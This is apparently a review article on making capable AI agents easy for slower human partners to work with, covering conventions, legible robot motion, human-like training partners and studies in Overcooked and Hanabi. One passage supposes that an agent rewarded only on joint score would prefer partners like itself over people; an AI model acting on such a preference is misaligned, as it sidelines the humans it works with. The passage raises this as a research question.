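# Making capable AI agents easy for slower, less capable human partners to work with

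## Conventions, predictability and the gap between partners

Human–AI coordination research studies machines and people who work on one task and share its result. The machine may be a robot arm clearing a table beside a person, a program with a human teammate in a game, or a language model whose written work a person has to check. In each case, a more capable machine does not automatically produce a better joint result. A program can play its half of a game without error and still leave its partner unable to tell what it is doing, or unable to do the other half in time.

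Some such failures come from human weakness, but two experts can fail in the same way if each learned the task with a different group of people. The experts' case is simpler, so it comes first.

### What a convention is

Lewis (1969), in *Convention*, set out to explain how people can keep to an arrangement that nobody ever agreed on. One of his examples is traffic on a winding two-lane road. No driver much cares whether she keeps to the left or to the right, so long as the oncoming drivers do likewise. For two drivers who meet, the payoffs look like this, with driver A's first in each cell:

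| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two cells are equilibria, meaning that neither driver could do better by switching sides alone. The two are equally good. But if a driver who learned in Britain meets one who learned in France, and each follows the rule that has always worked for her, they end up in a cell worth nothing. Neither has driven badly, and greater driving skill would not have helped either predict which side the other would take. Tossing a coin to choose a side would not help much, because they would still collide half the time.

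Lewis turned this into a definition. A regularity in how the members of a population behave in some recurring situation is a convention if:

1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do;
5. everyone would prefer that all conform to some other regularity, incompatible with this one, provided that at least all but one conformed to that.

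All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Lewis later loosened the definition to allow for occasional exceptions. The fourth condition is stronger than equilibrium, because a driver who keeps right must also want oncoming drivers to keep right. The fifth makes a convention arbitrary. Everyone eats, but eating is not a convention because no alternative would serve as well.

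Philosophers have disputed nearly every clause of Lewis's definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts. The objection that matters most for machines is Tyler Burge's. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a point of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. They surely still speak it by convention, so people can follow a convention without knowing that it has an alternative. A trained program need not represent any alternative either, and AI researchers commonly use a weaker definition that omits Lewis's conditions on knowledge. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) use "convention" for any complete specification of how both partners act, and "equilibrium convention" only when neither partner could score more by changing alone.

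Part of Lewis's account still applies, namely that a convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and that it works because the partners expect each other to follow it. For a program, "expect" is shorthand for training having fitted its behaviour to a partner who follows the convention.

Partners share skills that the task requires of anyone, as well as conventions specific to their team. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, compare dribbling in basketball, which a player needs with any team, with the hand signals that one team has settled on. In a simpler example, two players each pull one of four levers and score only if they pull the same lever and it is worth points. If only one lever is worth points, any competent stranger will pull it. If two are, the rules don't determine which one to pull, and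 the players need a history together or some luck. A newcomer who already knows the game therefore only has to learn a new partner's conventions, which is much less work than learning the game again.

### Policies, scores and partners

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing its next action based on what it has observed so far. In the games researchers use to study cooperation, the players earn a joint reward, a single score that counts equally for all of them, so nobody can gain by making a partner worse off.

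The usual way to train an agent for such a game is self-play, in which it practises with copies of itself. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, but that in cooperative games it tends to produce highly specialised conventions that do not carry over to other partners. The copies always agree on arbitrary choices, such as which side of the road to take, because they all follow the same policy.

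Cross-play exposes this by pairing an agent with a partner from a separate training run. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines the cross-play score of two trained pairs as the average result when the first player of each pair plays with the second player of the other. Suppose that four training runs of the driving game produce two pairs that drive on the left and two that drive on the right. Every pair scores 1 in self-play. But only one of the three other pairs that each pair meets drives on the same side, so the average cross-play score is one third. The gap of two thirds between the self-play and cross-play scores measures how far the agents depend on arbitrary choices.

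It is unclear how separate the training runs in such tests are, because most researchers run the same code several times from different random starting points, whereas two companies would each write their own. Wolski and colleagues checked whether this matters for Other-Play, a training method meant to discourage arbitrary conventions. They wrote 22 variants of the code, discarded 11 whose agents played poorly even with themselves, and found that agents scored about as well when paired across variants (4.85) as within one (4.89). This suggests that reusing the same code is a reasonable shortcut for that method in the one game tested. It is not evidence about human partners, whose conventions do not come from a training run.

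A best response is the policy that scores highest with a given partner, taking that partner's behaviour as fixed. The best response to someone who drives on the left is to drive on the left, even if one has had much more practice on the right. Hu and colleagues observe that if a program could accurately predict what a person would do in every situation, coordinating with that person would reduce to learning a best response to the predictions. The difficulty lies entirely in predicting people that accurately.

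An agent can safely assume that the other player will play well in a contest, but not when the two share a score. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to show why. In the competitive game, the program expects a strong reply and picks the branch that guarantees it 3 points. The human blunders, and the program gets 7. In the shared-score game, the program picks the branch that gives both players 8 if its partner replies correctly. The partner slips, and both get 1, the lowest score available. Unlike an opponent's mistake, a partner's mistake lowers the agent's own score, and the loss is largest when the agent's plan made no allowance for it.

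### Reading a partner's intentions

A person who works beside a robot also has to keep working out what it will do next. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separated two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. Behaviour is legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the agent's goal from it, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

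*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) uses handwriting to illustrate the difference between predictability and legibility. People write carefully when someone else has to read it, and fall back on habit in a diary. A friend who opened the diary would expect the scrawl but might not be able to read it. The same is true of movement. If two objects stand close together, a hand that reaches straight for one of them moves as anyone who knew its target would expect, but for much of the way it could be heading for either. A hand that swings wide of the wrong object shows its target early, but takes a path that nobody would have predicted. The mathematics of this trade-off is about robot motion, but the distinction applies more widely. For written work, such as a proof or a computer program, legibility means how well a reader can check it.

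### Overcooked and Hanabi

Much of the evidence on cooperation comes from two games. One is Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen. Researchers use a simplified version built by Carroll and colleagues, which has only onions, dishes and soup. A cook puts three onions in a pot, the soup cooks for 20 time steps, and then someone fetches a dish, fills it and carries it to the serving counter, which earns every player 20 points. The team serves as many soups as it can before time runs out. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stay put, or interact with whatever is in front of it. Human players in the study *CooT* (2025) used the arrow keys and the space bar, and were warned that two cooks cannot occupy the same spot.

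That restriction causes much of the trouble. Of the five original kitchens, one is so cramped that the cooks constantly get in each other's way, another is a ring they have to move around without meeting head-on, and a third divides the supplies so that neither cook can finish a soup alone. Conventions form over small things. Sarkar and colleagues describe an agent that has only ever received onions from its right and may not react properly when a human brings them from the left. The game is still a standard test with real people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports on 73 participants who played in two of the original kitchens.

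Hanabi is a card game where players hold their cards facing outwards, so everyone sees every hand except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI. Two to five players share a deck of 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card it places, up to 25.

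On each turn a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a number and points out all the cards in one teammate's hand that match it. This spends one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card, possibly without knowing what it is. A card that does not fit costs the team one of its three lives, and losing the third ends the game with a score of zero.

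Completing a stack also recovers a token. If the deck runs out first, everyone takes one last turn.

Bard and colleagues calculate that the tokens limit a team to 29 hints in a game, too few to spell out the colour and number of all 25 cards it needs to play. So players have to read more into a hint than it literally states. If a teammate uses a token to point out one red card, the most likely reason is that the card is playable now, though the hint gave only its colour. Human enthusiasts have built systems on such inferences, which they publish and teach. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, found that the cards played by one such community failed about 26 percentage points less often than the literal content of the hints would predict. Programs that train together invent their own systems, and don't need to choose ones that a person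 could guess.

### Skill, speed, and the cost of remembering

Two equally capable partners can fail to work together just because they follow different conventions. When one partner is more capable than the other, three more problems can arise, and it helps to distinguish them because their remedies differ.

The most familiar gap between partners is in skill. A strong tennis player paired with a beginner in doubles might rush the net, which works with her usual partner but leaves the beginner to return shots he cannot reach. Skill at a task is measurably different from skill at accommodating a weaker partner. In the team chess variants of *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), agents built to work with weak partners outperformed a leading chess program, although they were worse at ordinary chess.

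Speed is a separate problem. An agent can be too fast for a partner even when both are competent, just as someone can read out a phone number faster than the listener can write it down. According to *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), Overcooked runs at ten steps a second and an agent acts on every one, while a person usually manages three or four actions a second. The researchers slowed their agents down to match. In the human study of *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), the game instead waited until every player had acted. Both are sensible ways to isolate coordination, but we can't infer much from a good result under either about an agent running at full speed.

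The remaining part is the effort of remembering and communicating. An employee who files everything under a scheme of two hundred abbreviations may never have to look one up, but a new hire has to consult a list or interrupt her every time, and may reasonably decide to keep his own folder. Bard and colleagues point out that in Hanabi, even if someone could write down the right move for every situation, people could not practically memorise them all or expect their teammates to. A program can easily store a policy of that size, so it can settle on a code that is very efficient between two programs but hopeless for a person. Slowing the game down would only partly help.

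The three also compound, because a player who has to stop and recall what a signal means falls behind and makes worse moves as a result.

If a capable agent is rewarded only for the joint score, and it scores higher with a copy of itself than with a person, it has a reason to choose the copy whenever it has a say in who its partner is. Research therefore needs to address both how to make such an agent easy for a slower, less capable partner to work with and whether the agent has reason to prefer partners like itself.

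## Movements and plans that show what an agent intends

Suppose a robot arm and a person are clearing a table, and she will take whichever of two bottles the robot doesn't. If the robot reaches directly for its bottle, she may have to wait to see which one it is taking. To plan a more legible reach, the robot's designers need a model of what she concludes from the part of the movement she has seen.

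### How an observer infers a goal

Dragan and colleagues based their model on the principle of rational action from developmental psychology, which holds that people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. Experiments suggest that people expect this of robots too.

The model gives each path a cost, C, which stands for whatever the observer thinks the robot is trying to keep low, such as distance. In her eyes a path's probability falls exponentially with its cost, so a slight detour is a little surprising and a long one very surprising. Suppose the hand started at S and has reached Q. For each candidate goal G, the observer considers what share of all the paths from S to G would have begun the way this one did. Nobody can add up every possible path, so the model lets the cheapest path stand in for the rest. Bayes' rule then gives

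P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C(S→Q) − C\*(Q→G)) / exp(−C\*(S→G))

Here C(S→Q) is the cost of the movement so far, C\* is the lowest possible cost between two points, and P(G) is how likely the goal was before anything moved. The sign ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to 1. The fraction compares the path so far, continued from Q to G at the lowest cost, with the lowest-cost path to G from the start. A goal becomes less likely the more the path so far would be a detour on the way to it.

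Suppose a robot's hand starts at (0, 0), with one bottle at (3, 4) and another at (−3, 4). Cost is distance, both bottles are equally likely beforehand, and the robot wants the one on the right. Both bottles are 5 units from the start, so the denominators cancel. After moving two units straight towards the right-hand bottle, the hand is at (1.2, 1.6), which is 3 units from that bottle and about 4.84 from the other. The observer gives the right-hand bottle a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(3 − 4.84)), or about 0.86. If the hand instead moves two units sideways, it reaches (2, 0), which is 4.12 units from the right-hand bottle and 6.40 from the other. The hand is further from its target than on the straight path, but the observer gives that target a higher probability, about 0.91.

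The legibility score of a whole path is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal along the way, with early moments weighted more:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

A common choice for the weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the time of arrival. The weighting matters, as the two paths show if the hand moves at constant speed and heads straight for the bottle after its sideways start:

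| Distance travelled | Straight path | Sideways first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The detour helps only early on. By the third unit the straight path is just as clear, so an observer who doesn't need to know until then gains nothing from the detour. With the weights above, the straight path scores about 0.77 and the bent one about 0.83.

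The bent path is also about 6.1 units long instead of 5, so an observer who already knew the goal would consider the straight path about three times as probable. Legibility and predictability conflict here because predictability depends on the total cost of the path, while legibility depends on the difference between the costs of finishing at one goal and at the other. The cost of the path so far, C(S→Q), is the same for both goals and cancels out, so the legibility score does not penalise a detour as such.

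How much legibility and predictability conflict depends on the scene. Dragan and Srinivasa generate legible paths by starting with the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusting it to raise its legibility score. This optimisation produces exaggerated movement, a technique animators have long used, although nobody programmed the exaggeration. The closer together the goals, the more the path bends. But when three goals are in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the direct path, because bending either way would suggest a neighbouring goal.

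### Exaggeration and its limits

Dragan and Srinivasa first tested whether people also see the conflict between moving as expected and making the target clear. They showed 432 people online a video of a reach for one of two nearby objects. The character was a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human whose head was cropped out so that viewers couldn't use his gaze as a clue. Some participants rated how well the movement matched what they had expected. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the target. On a score that combined speed with correctness, exaggerated reaches averaged 6.75 and direct ones 5.73, while random guessing would have scored about 2.5. Participants rated direct reaches as matching their expectations better, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Both differences were statistically significant, but each accounted for only about 2% of the variation between answers.

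HERB was the exception, as people found its direct reach no more expected than its exaggerated one. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the bottle, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object unless it came round from the side. Another expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and another expected it to push against the other object as a prop. These people may well have been reasoning about efficiency, as the model assumes, but each had a different idea of what was efficient for HERB, so a robot that plans around a single cost function will misjudge what most of them expect.

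The cancelled term causes another weakness in the model. If the hand in the worked example went 100 units to the right, the formula would give the right-hand bottle a probability above 0.99. A person would have decided long before then that the robot was broken or had a different goal. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the cost of the path and let the optimiser exaggerate only within that limit.

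To find out where the cap should be, the researchers had 297 people each watch a dot follow one of seven paths, from the direct one to one with a cap of 320. Legibility rose up to a cap of 40 and then levelled off, though the researchers had expected it to fall. Most viewers of the wildest path had stopped the video almost at once and never saw the strange part in the middle. The researchers then showed 90 new people the whole first half of a path before asking for a guess. Accuracy and confidence were now higher at 40 than at either extreme, and viewers of the wildest path were much more willing to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal.

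There is some evidence that motion that helps people make better guesses about a video also improves teamwork, though it need not. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) describes a physical task in which predictable and legible motion improved joint performance and people's trust and comfort.

### Plans whose remainder is easy to guess

Often the partner already knows the goal and wants to know how the agent will get there. If a household robot is helping with dinner, the cook knows that all the vegetables need chopping, and would like to know which one comes next. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, call a plan t-predictable to the extent that someone who knows the goal and has seen the first t actions can infer all the remaining ones:

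t-predictability = P(remaining actions | start, goal, first t actions)

When t is zero, this is ordinary predictability applied to the whole plan. The observer again expects low costs and assigns each plan a probability proportional to exp(−β · cost). The coefficient β measures how strongly she expects efficiency. When β is very high, she expects only the lowest-cost plan, and when β is zero, she considers every plan equally likely.

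A legible reach conveys a goal that is already fixed, whereas a t-predictable planner can choose the ending as well as the beginning. It looks for an ending that people can easily guess from the beginning. In one of Fisac and colleagues' examples, a robot has to visit five targets. The shortest route begins at target 5 and obviously goes to target 4 next, but the order of the other three is hard to guess. If the robot begins at target 1, the route is longer, but people can easily guess that it will continue 2, 3, 4, 5. For the same reason, a robot choosing between two passages should take the narrower one, which leaves less doubt about the rest of its path.

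In an online study, 200 people watched robots visit up to two of five or six targets, then predicted the order of the remaining visits. Each person saw three planners, designed for observers who had seen zero, one or two visits. The model's probabilities correlated strongly with how often people were right (r = 0.87). Each planner did best when people saw the number of visits it was designed for, although after two visits the two-visit planner's lead over the one-visit planner was not statistically significant.

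People didn't always prefer the planner they predicted best. The two-visit planner could waste both of its opening moves, and some participants complained of its "weird starting points". After two visits, participants liked the one-visit planner at least as much. Fisac and colleagues suggest optimising a weighted mixture of several values of t, because the partner experiences the opening moves too.

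They then tested the one-visit planner with 14 people in a laboratory. A wheeled robot drove round five "power sources" projected on the floor, while the participant steered a small toy robot by smartphone and had to jam the sensors at the third, fourth and fifth sources before the big robot got there. To do this, the participant had to set off before the robot's destination was obvious. People completed more trials with the one-visit planner than with the shortest-route planner, and 12 of the 14 preferred it. The sample is small, but unlike a video study, the task measures what a partner can do with a correct guess.

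### How well legibility scores match human guesses

Most researchers test a new legibility method on paths that the method itself generated. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, instead made a fixed set of paths by hand, had people guess the goals, and checked how well ten existing scoring methods ranked the same paths.

In the first of two tests, 640 people watched a real arm reach for one of three objects. Each viewer saw one of eight paths, cut off at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way, and then complete. The scores' rank correlations with viewers' accuracy were around 0.5 in size, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some were negative because those methods also penalise long paths, while viewers guess better after seeing more of the path. The method that clearly did best computes its score from human guesses, so its score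 is hardly a prediction.

In the second test, 102 people saw two simulated paths from one of three angles. The angle changed how well they guessed, but only two of the ten methods take it into account. Dragan and colleagues' score correlated negatively with human accuracy in this test, because it rated the straighter path as more legible and people did not. With only two paths, that is one wrong comparison, which isn't strong evidence against a formula that had done about as well as competing methods in the first test. The overall result, a correlation of 0.5, is more troubling because it means that a robot can improve its score considerably without becoming much easier to read.

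This matters for the newest methods of generating motion, because their developers have mostly evaluated them with such scores. Many use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a path through a series of small corrections learned from examples. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) presents one with a setting that runs from −1 (as ambiguous as possible) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (as legible as possible). At the top setting, it matched Legibility Diffuser, an earlier method that can only produce very legible paths. All the tests were simulated reaches, with no human observers.

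Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) automated the choice between legible and efficient movement in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*. They froze a trained diffusion model and added two small networks, one trained on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. Before moving, the robot checks whether another goal lies inside an ellipse drawn around the route to its own goal. If so, the legible network guides the movement, and otherwise the efficient one does. When the goals were close together, the method scored 0.70 for keeping away from the wrong object and 0.43 for efficiency, against 0.89 and 0.13 for Legibility Diffuser. When they were far apart, its efficiency was 0.80 against 0.31. It is sensible to exaggerate a movement only when another goal could be mistaken for the robot's own, and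 the method also ran on a real robot arm. However, the score for keeping away from the wrong object is based on distance rather than human judgement, and the researchers have yet to run a user study.

A robot also has to balance legibility against other aims. *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (Jain, Chen and colleagues, 2020) combines legibility with smoothness, closeness to the robot's normal path, distance from the person and visibility to the person. The last two conflict when keeping the arm away from the person takes it out of her sight.

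### Which intention to show, and to whom

The formula needs a list of candidate goals, which someone has to choose. For a reaching arm, the candidates are the objects on the table. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, argue that possible destinations are the wrong candidates for a robot coming down a corridor, because anyone can see that it is heading for the far end. An oncoming pedestrian wants to know which side it will pass on.

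A robot that clearly communicates something its partner already knows is apparently no better than one that communicates nothing. In one study, 45 people walked back and forth in a hallway two metres wide, sticking labels on a pad at each end, while a robot came the other way. Each person met five versions of the robot. One signalled its destination, which people already knew, one signalled a passing side chosen at random, two chose a side in response to the pedestrian's movement, and one avoided collisions without signalling anything. People changed speed most abruptly with the robot that signalled its destination. They rated its competence at 4.6 out of 9, against about 5.7 for the two responsive robots and 5.1 for the one that signalled nothing.

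Part of the responsive robots' advantage came from accommodating the pedestrian rather than from signalling clearly, because they also took the side that the pedestrian seemed to be leaving free. The robot with a fixed side is the fairer test of signalling alone. People moved more smoothly with it than with the destination robot, but did not rate it significantly better.

A robot that shares control with a person, such as an assistive arm, pursues the person's goal rather than its own. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes that the robot's movement should show its current estimate of that goal, and that the amount of control it takes over should show how certain the estimate is. The user can then notice a wrong estimate before the robot acts on it.

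All these methods also assume that someone is watching. Goyal and colleagues model inattention by dividing every cost by a number, λ, that grows as attention falls. In their worked example, a λ of 4 lowers the observer's confidence after two units from 0.86 to 0.61 for the straight path and from 0.91 to 0.64 for the bent one. The bent path requires the same extra movement as before, but its advantage in confidence is roughly halved. In a second study, with 45 people and deliberate distractions, legible motion still helped people walk smoothly, although their ratings did not consistently reflect this. Legible motion therefore seems to help even when attention is divided, at least when the signal is a large object moving to one side of a narrow hallway.

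Even attentive observers may not act on what they see. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes. They could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they thought it was going wrong. The participants were split into six groups of ten. Depending on the group, the arm's planned movements would have succeeded in either 75% or 25% of its 64 trials, and its motion was legible, predictable or deliberately misleading.

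The researchers expected legible motion to lead to earlier and more accurate corrections, but found no evidence of either. With the competent robot, the first correction came after an average of 13.6 seconds when the motion was legible, with about 16% of the path remaining, and 13.5 seconds when it was predictable, with about 14% remaining. Judging by the table above, one possible reason is that a direct path has also revealed its goal by then, so people who wait that long don't benefit from an early signal. Half of the robot's planned errors were also near misses that would have ended on the bare workbench, which an observer comparing the holes would not have considered a possible goal. However, with only ten people per group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

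Competence made more difference than legibility. People failed to correct 11% of the weak robot's errors but only 3% of the competent robot's. They also corrected 10% of the movements that the competent robot would have completed successfully, compared with 2% for the weak robot. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and step in at the first sign of trouble.

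This complicates a promising remedy for the problem with HERB. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) note that an observer may not share the robot's cost function or be able to reproduce its planning. They propose learning people's expectations from the movements they demonstrate and the moments when they intervene, treating an uninterrupted movement as more likely to be expected. But if people let a weak robot's mistakes pass and interrupt a strong robot's successes, the same movement will look expected or unexpected depending on the robot's track record, and the estimate would have to correct for that.

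### When the best plan is beyond the observer

In the formula, C\* is the cost of the best way to continue. People can judge this cost by eye when a hand is moving over a table, but a capable agent may know of a better way to continue that its partner cannot see.

Suppose that, because of how the robot's joints are built, its most efficient route to the right-hand bottle begins with a swing to the left. After the robot has moved two units left, an observer who expects it to minimize distance assigns a probability of 0.91 to the left-hand bottle. She is confidently wrong, and will probably reach for the right-hand bottle, which the robot is about to take. The movement was efficient and her reasoning followed the model exactly, so the error comes entirely from the difference between what the robot minimizes and what she thinks it minimizes. A planner that knew what she expects could calculate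 legibility from that instead and accept a less efficient route.

When a plan is long, an observer may be unable to predict the rest of it from the robot's first move. Fisac and colleagues expect β to fall as tasks get harder, because people become less able to tell good plans from bad ones. If β fell to zero, then after the first of five visits all 24 possible orders of the rest would look equally likely, whichever target the robot had started with. The observer would have a better chance of guessing the order only if the task left fewer ways to continue. With two visits left, for example, there would be just two possible orders.

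An observer also can't easily tell a bad plan from one that is too good for her to follow. Fisac and colleagues' shortest-route robot was the most efficient of the three, but some people who had to predict it after one or two visits compared it to "a dysfunctional computer". One participant wondered whether the robot was in fact efficient: "maybe I'm a dumb human". If that person had been able to take over the controls, it would not have been obvious whether to do so. The needless corrections in Wang and colleagues' study suggest that many people would intervene.

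One response is to teach the observer. Dragan and Srinivasa report preliminary evidence that people can learn to anticipate a robot's movements by watching it, but that this works much less well when the robot minimises something unnatural. Another response is for the robot to behave more simply. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend that a robot outside its tested conditions fall back on plain, recognisable behaviour, and that it give way or ask when its movement cannot resolve an ambiguity. That is probably right for a robot near people, but it means giving up the better plan. In the worked example, making the goal clear early added 1.1 units of distance. When the partner cannot follow the best plan at all, the loss is the whole difference between that plan and the best one she can follow. None of these studies measured how large that loss becomes as agents improve.

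## Training with human-like and varied partners

A motion planner can use an explicit model of what its partner will infer, but an agent that learns by practice adapts only to the partners it trains with. In self-play, those partners are copies of itself. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues used their simplified version of Overcooked to measure how well self-play agents perform when a person replaces the copy.

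### Agents that expect a copy of themselves

Their self-play agents had become very specialised. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents used only the top one. People use both, so an agent would stand waiting for a soup from the top pot while its partner filled the bottom one. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually expected everyone to go round in one particular direction for each part of the job. When a person came the other way, the two kept colliding until the person gave way. A planning program had a similar problem. It recalculated a near-optimal plan for both cooks after every move, but it always assumed that its partner would move optimally, and people are much slower than that.

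Carroll and colleagues wanted the agent to practise with a more human-like partner. They paid online workers to play in pairs and discarded games that were cut short or that scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone, which left 12 to 17 games per kitchen. They then trained a small neural network on these games to predict a player's next action from 64 features of the situation, such as the distance to the nearest onion. The result is a behavioural clone, a model that imitates recorded human play. The clones were crude and sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers made them act at random after three steps in the same spot. In three kitchens most clones scored about as well as an average person, and in the other two they did much worse.

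The researchers made two clones for each kitchen from separate halves of the data. They trained the new agent to learn a best response to one clone and used the other to stand in for a person in the tests. The agent began with self-play and gradually switched to training with the clone, because agents that started with a competent clone tended to let it do all the cooking.

Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves, but with the stand-in they struggled to match a clone's score. The agent trained with a clone scored higher than both, but lower than an agent trained with the stand-in itself. The gap between those two trained agents shows how much an inaccurate model of the partner lowers the score.

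Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent did better than self-play in three kitchens and about as well in the other two. Its overall lead was statistically significant (p = .01). In some kitchens, people also scored significantly more with it than pairs of people did together. Before this analysis, the researchers removed 41 games, some because they were incomplete and others because the participant seemed more interested in obstructing the agent than in cooking. With every game included, the lead over self-play was just short of significant (p = .06).

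The effect was also smaller with people than in simulation, probably because people learn. In the most cramped kitchen, self-play agents kept taking one route to the serving counter even when someone was blocking it. People learned to move aside, which a clone cannot learn to do. Tests with clones therefore exaggerate how badly a rigid agent will do with a person.

More accurate clones of human players should reduce the harm from a wrong model of the partner. In *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026), an imitator that also models a player's inner speech scored 151.8 with a simulated human partner in the cramped kitchen, compared with 115.8 for an ordinary clone. The difference was smaller in the kitchen with two pots (227.6 compared with 215.8). Because both comparisons used simulated partners, they don't show whether the improved imitator is also closer to a real person.

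### Charging an agent for departing from human play

A clone also tends to play worse than the people it copies. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* (2022) notes that this happens in chess, Go and Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at the same time and both compete and cooperate. One solution is to let the agent improve on the clone but charge it for moving away from human behaviour:

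objective = expected reward − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the agent's policy and τ is the clone's, which researchers call the anchor. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are in a given situation:

KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) · ln[π(a) / τ(a)]

The sum runs over the available actions, a. It is zero if the two policies choose every action equally often, and it becomes large if the agent often does something that people almost never do. The coefficient λ sets the price. For a single choice with known rewards, the best policy under this objective is

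π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(reward(a) / λ)

so the agent starts from the human frequencies and shifts towards whatever earns more. Suppose nine people in ten take route A, and route B is worth one point more. With λ at 10, the agent takes route B 11% of the time, hardly more than people do. With λ at 1 it does so 23% of the time, and with λ at 0.1 almost always.

In the driving game, left and right are equally good if both drivers choose the same side. Suppose people keep right nine times in ten, and two copies of an agent are trained with λ at 0.5. The anchor makes each copy lean right, which earns the other more reward for keeping right, and the pair ends up keeping right about 98% of the time. With λ at 0.1, the pair could also get stuck keeping left. Once both do so, an agent that switched alone would lose more reward than it would gain by avoiding the small penalty for being unlike people. A weak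 anchor therefore does not guarantee a human convention, and the outcome may depend on where training begins.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) applied this objective, under the name piKL, to a program that looks ahead before each move in "no-press" Diplomacy, a version of the game in which players cannot send messages. With λ at 0.001, the program scored about 5% more than one without an anchor and was about 6% better at predicting human moves. With λ at 0.1, it predicted human moves as well as the clone did and played significantly better than the clone. So in this game, the program could stay close to human play without becoming weaker. But the human moves came from 226 recorded games, and the program's opponent in matches was the clone.

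Researchers have also used a similar method in driving, and *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) was an early example. Driving researchers usually reverse the order of the two policies, using KL(τ ‖ π). According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), this version penalises an agent for abandoning actions that people often take, but lets it adapt where a new city requires it.

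Training an agent to drive among people may take very little human data. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy on about 60 years of simulated self-play, anchored to a policy cloned from 30 minutes of human driving. The reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Among recorded human traffic, the anchored policy caused a collision in 0.7% of scenarios, compared with 2.1% for plain self-play and 1.6% for a leading imitation method trained on 52 days of human driving.

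The anchored policy left the road more often (1.4% against 0.6%), and with only ten minutes of data, total collisions rose, although fewer were the agent's fault. The bigger limitation is that the recorded drivers followed their original paths whatever the agent did, so they could not brake for it or wait to see whether it would go first. The test therefore shows only that the agent fits into traffic that does not react to it.

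### Pools of partners made without human data

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues aimed to train a cooperative agent without any recordings of people, using a method called Fictitious Co-Play. In the first stage, 32 agents train separately in self-play, so they may settle arbitrary choices differently. The researchers save three copies of each agent, from before training, when it earns half its final reward, and at the end. In the second stage, a new agent learns a best response to all 96 copies. These partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

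The early copies stand in for less skilled partners, and they turned out to matter more than anything else in the pool. Average deliveries per game fell sharply when the researchers left them out:

| Test partner | Full pool | Fully trained partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural clone | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The same was true with people. In an online study, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. They delivered more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with any agent from the rival training methods, and they preferred it to the others. Removing the early copies again made the agent significantly worse. This may be partly because the participants spent much of the game standing still. An agent that practised with beginners has had partners that do this, unlike a fully trained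 self-play agent. The Fictitious Co-Play agent also moved more than the other agents in four of the five kitchens, which suggests that it was better at getting round people.

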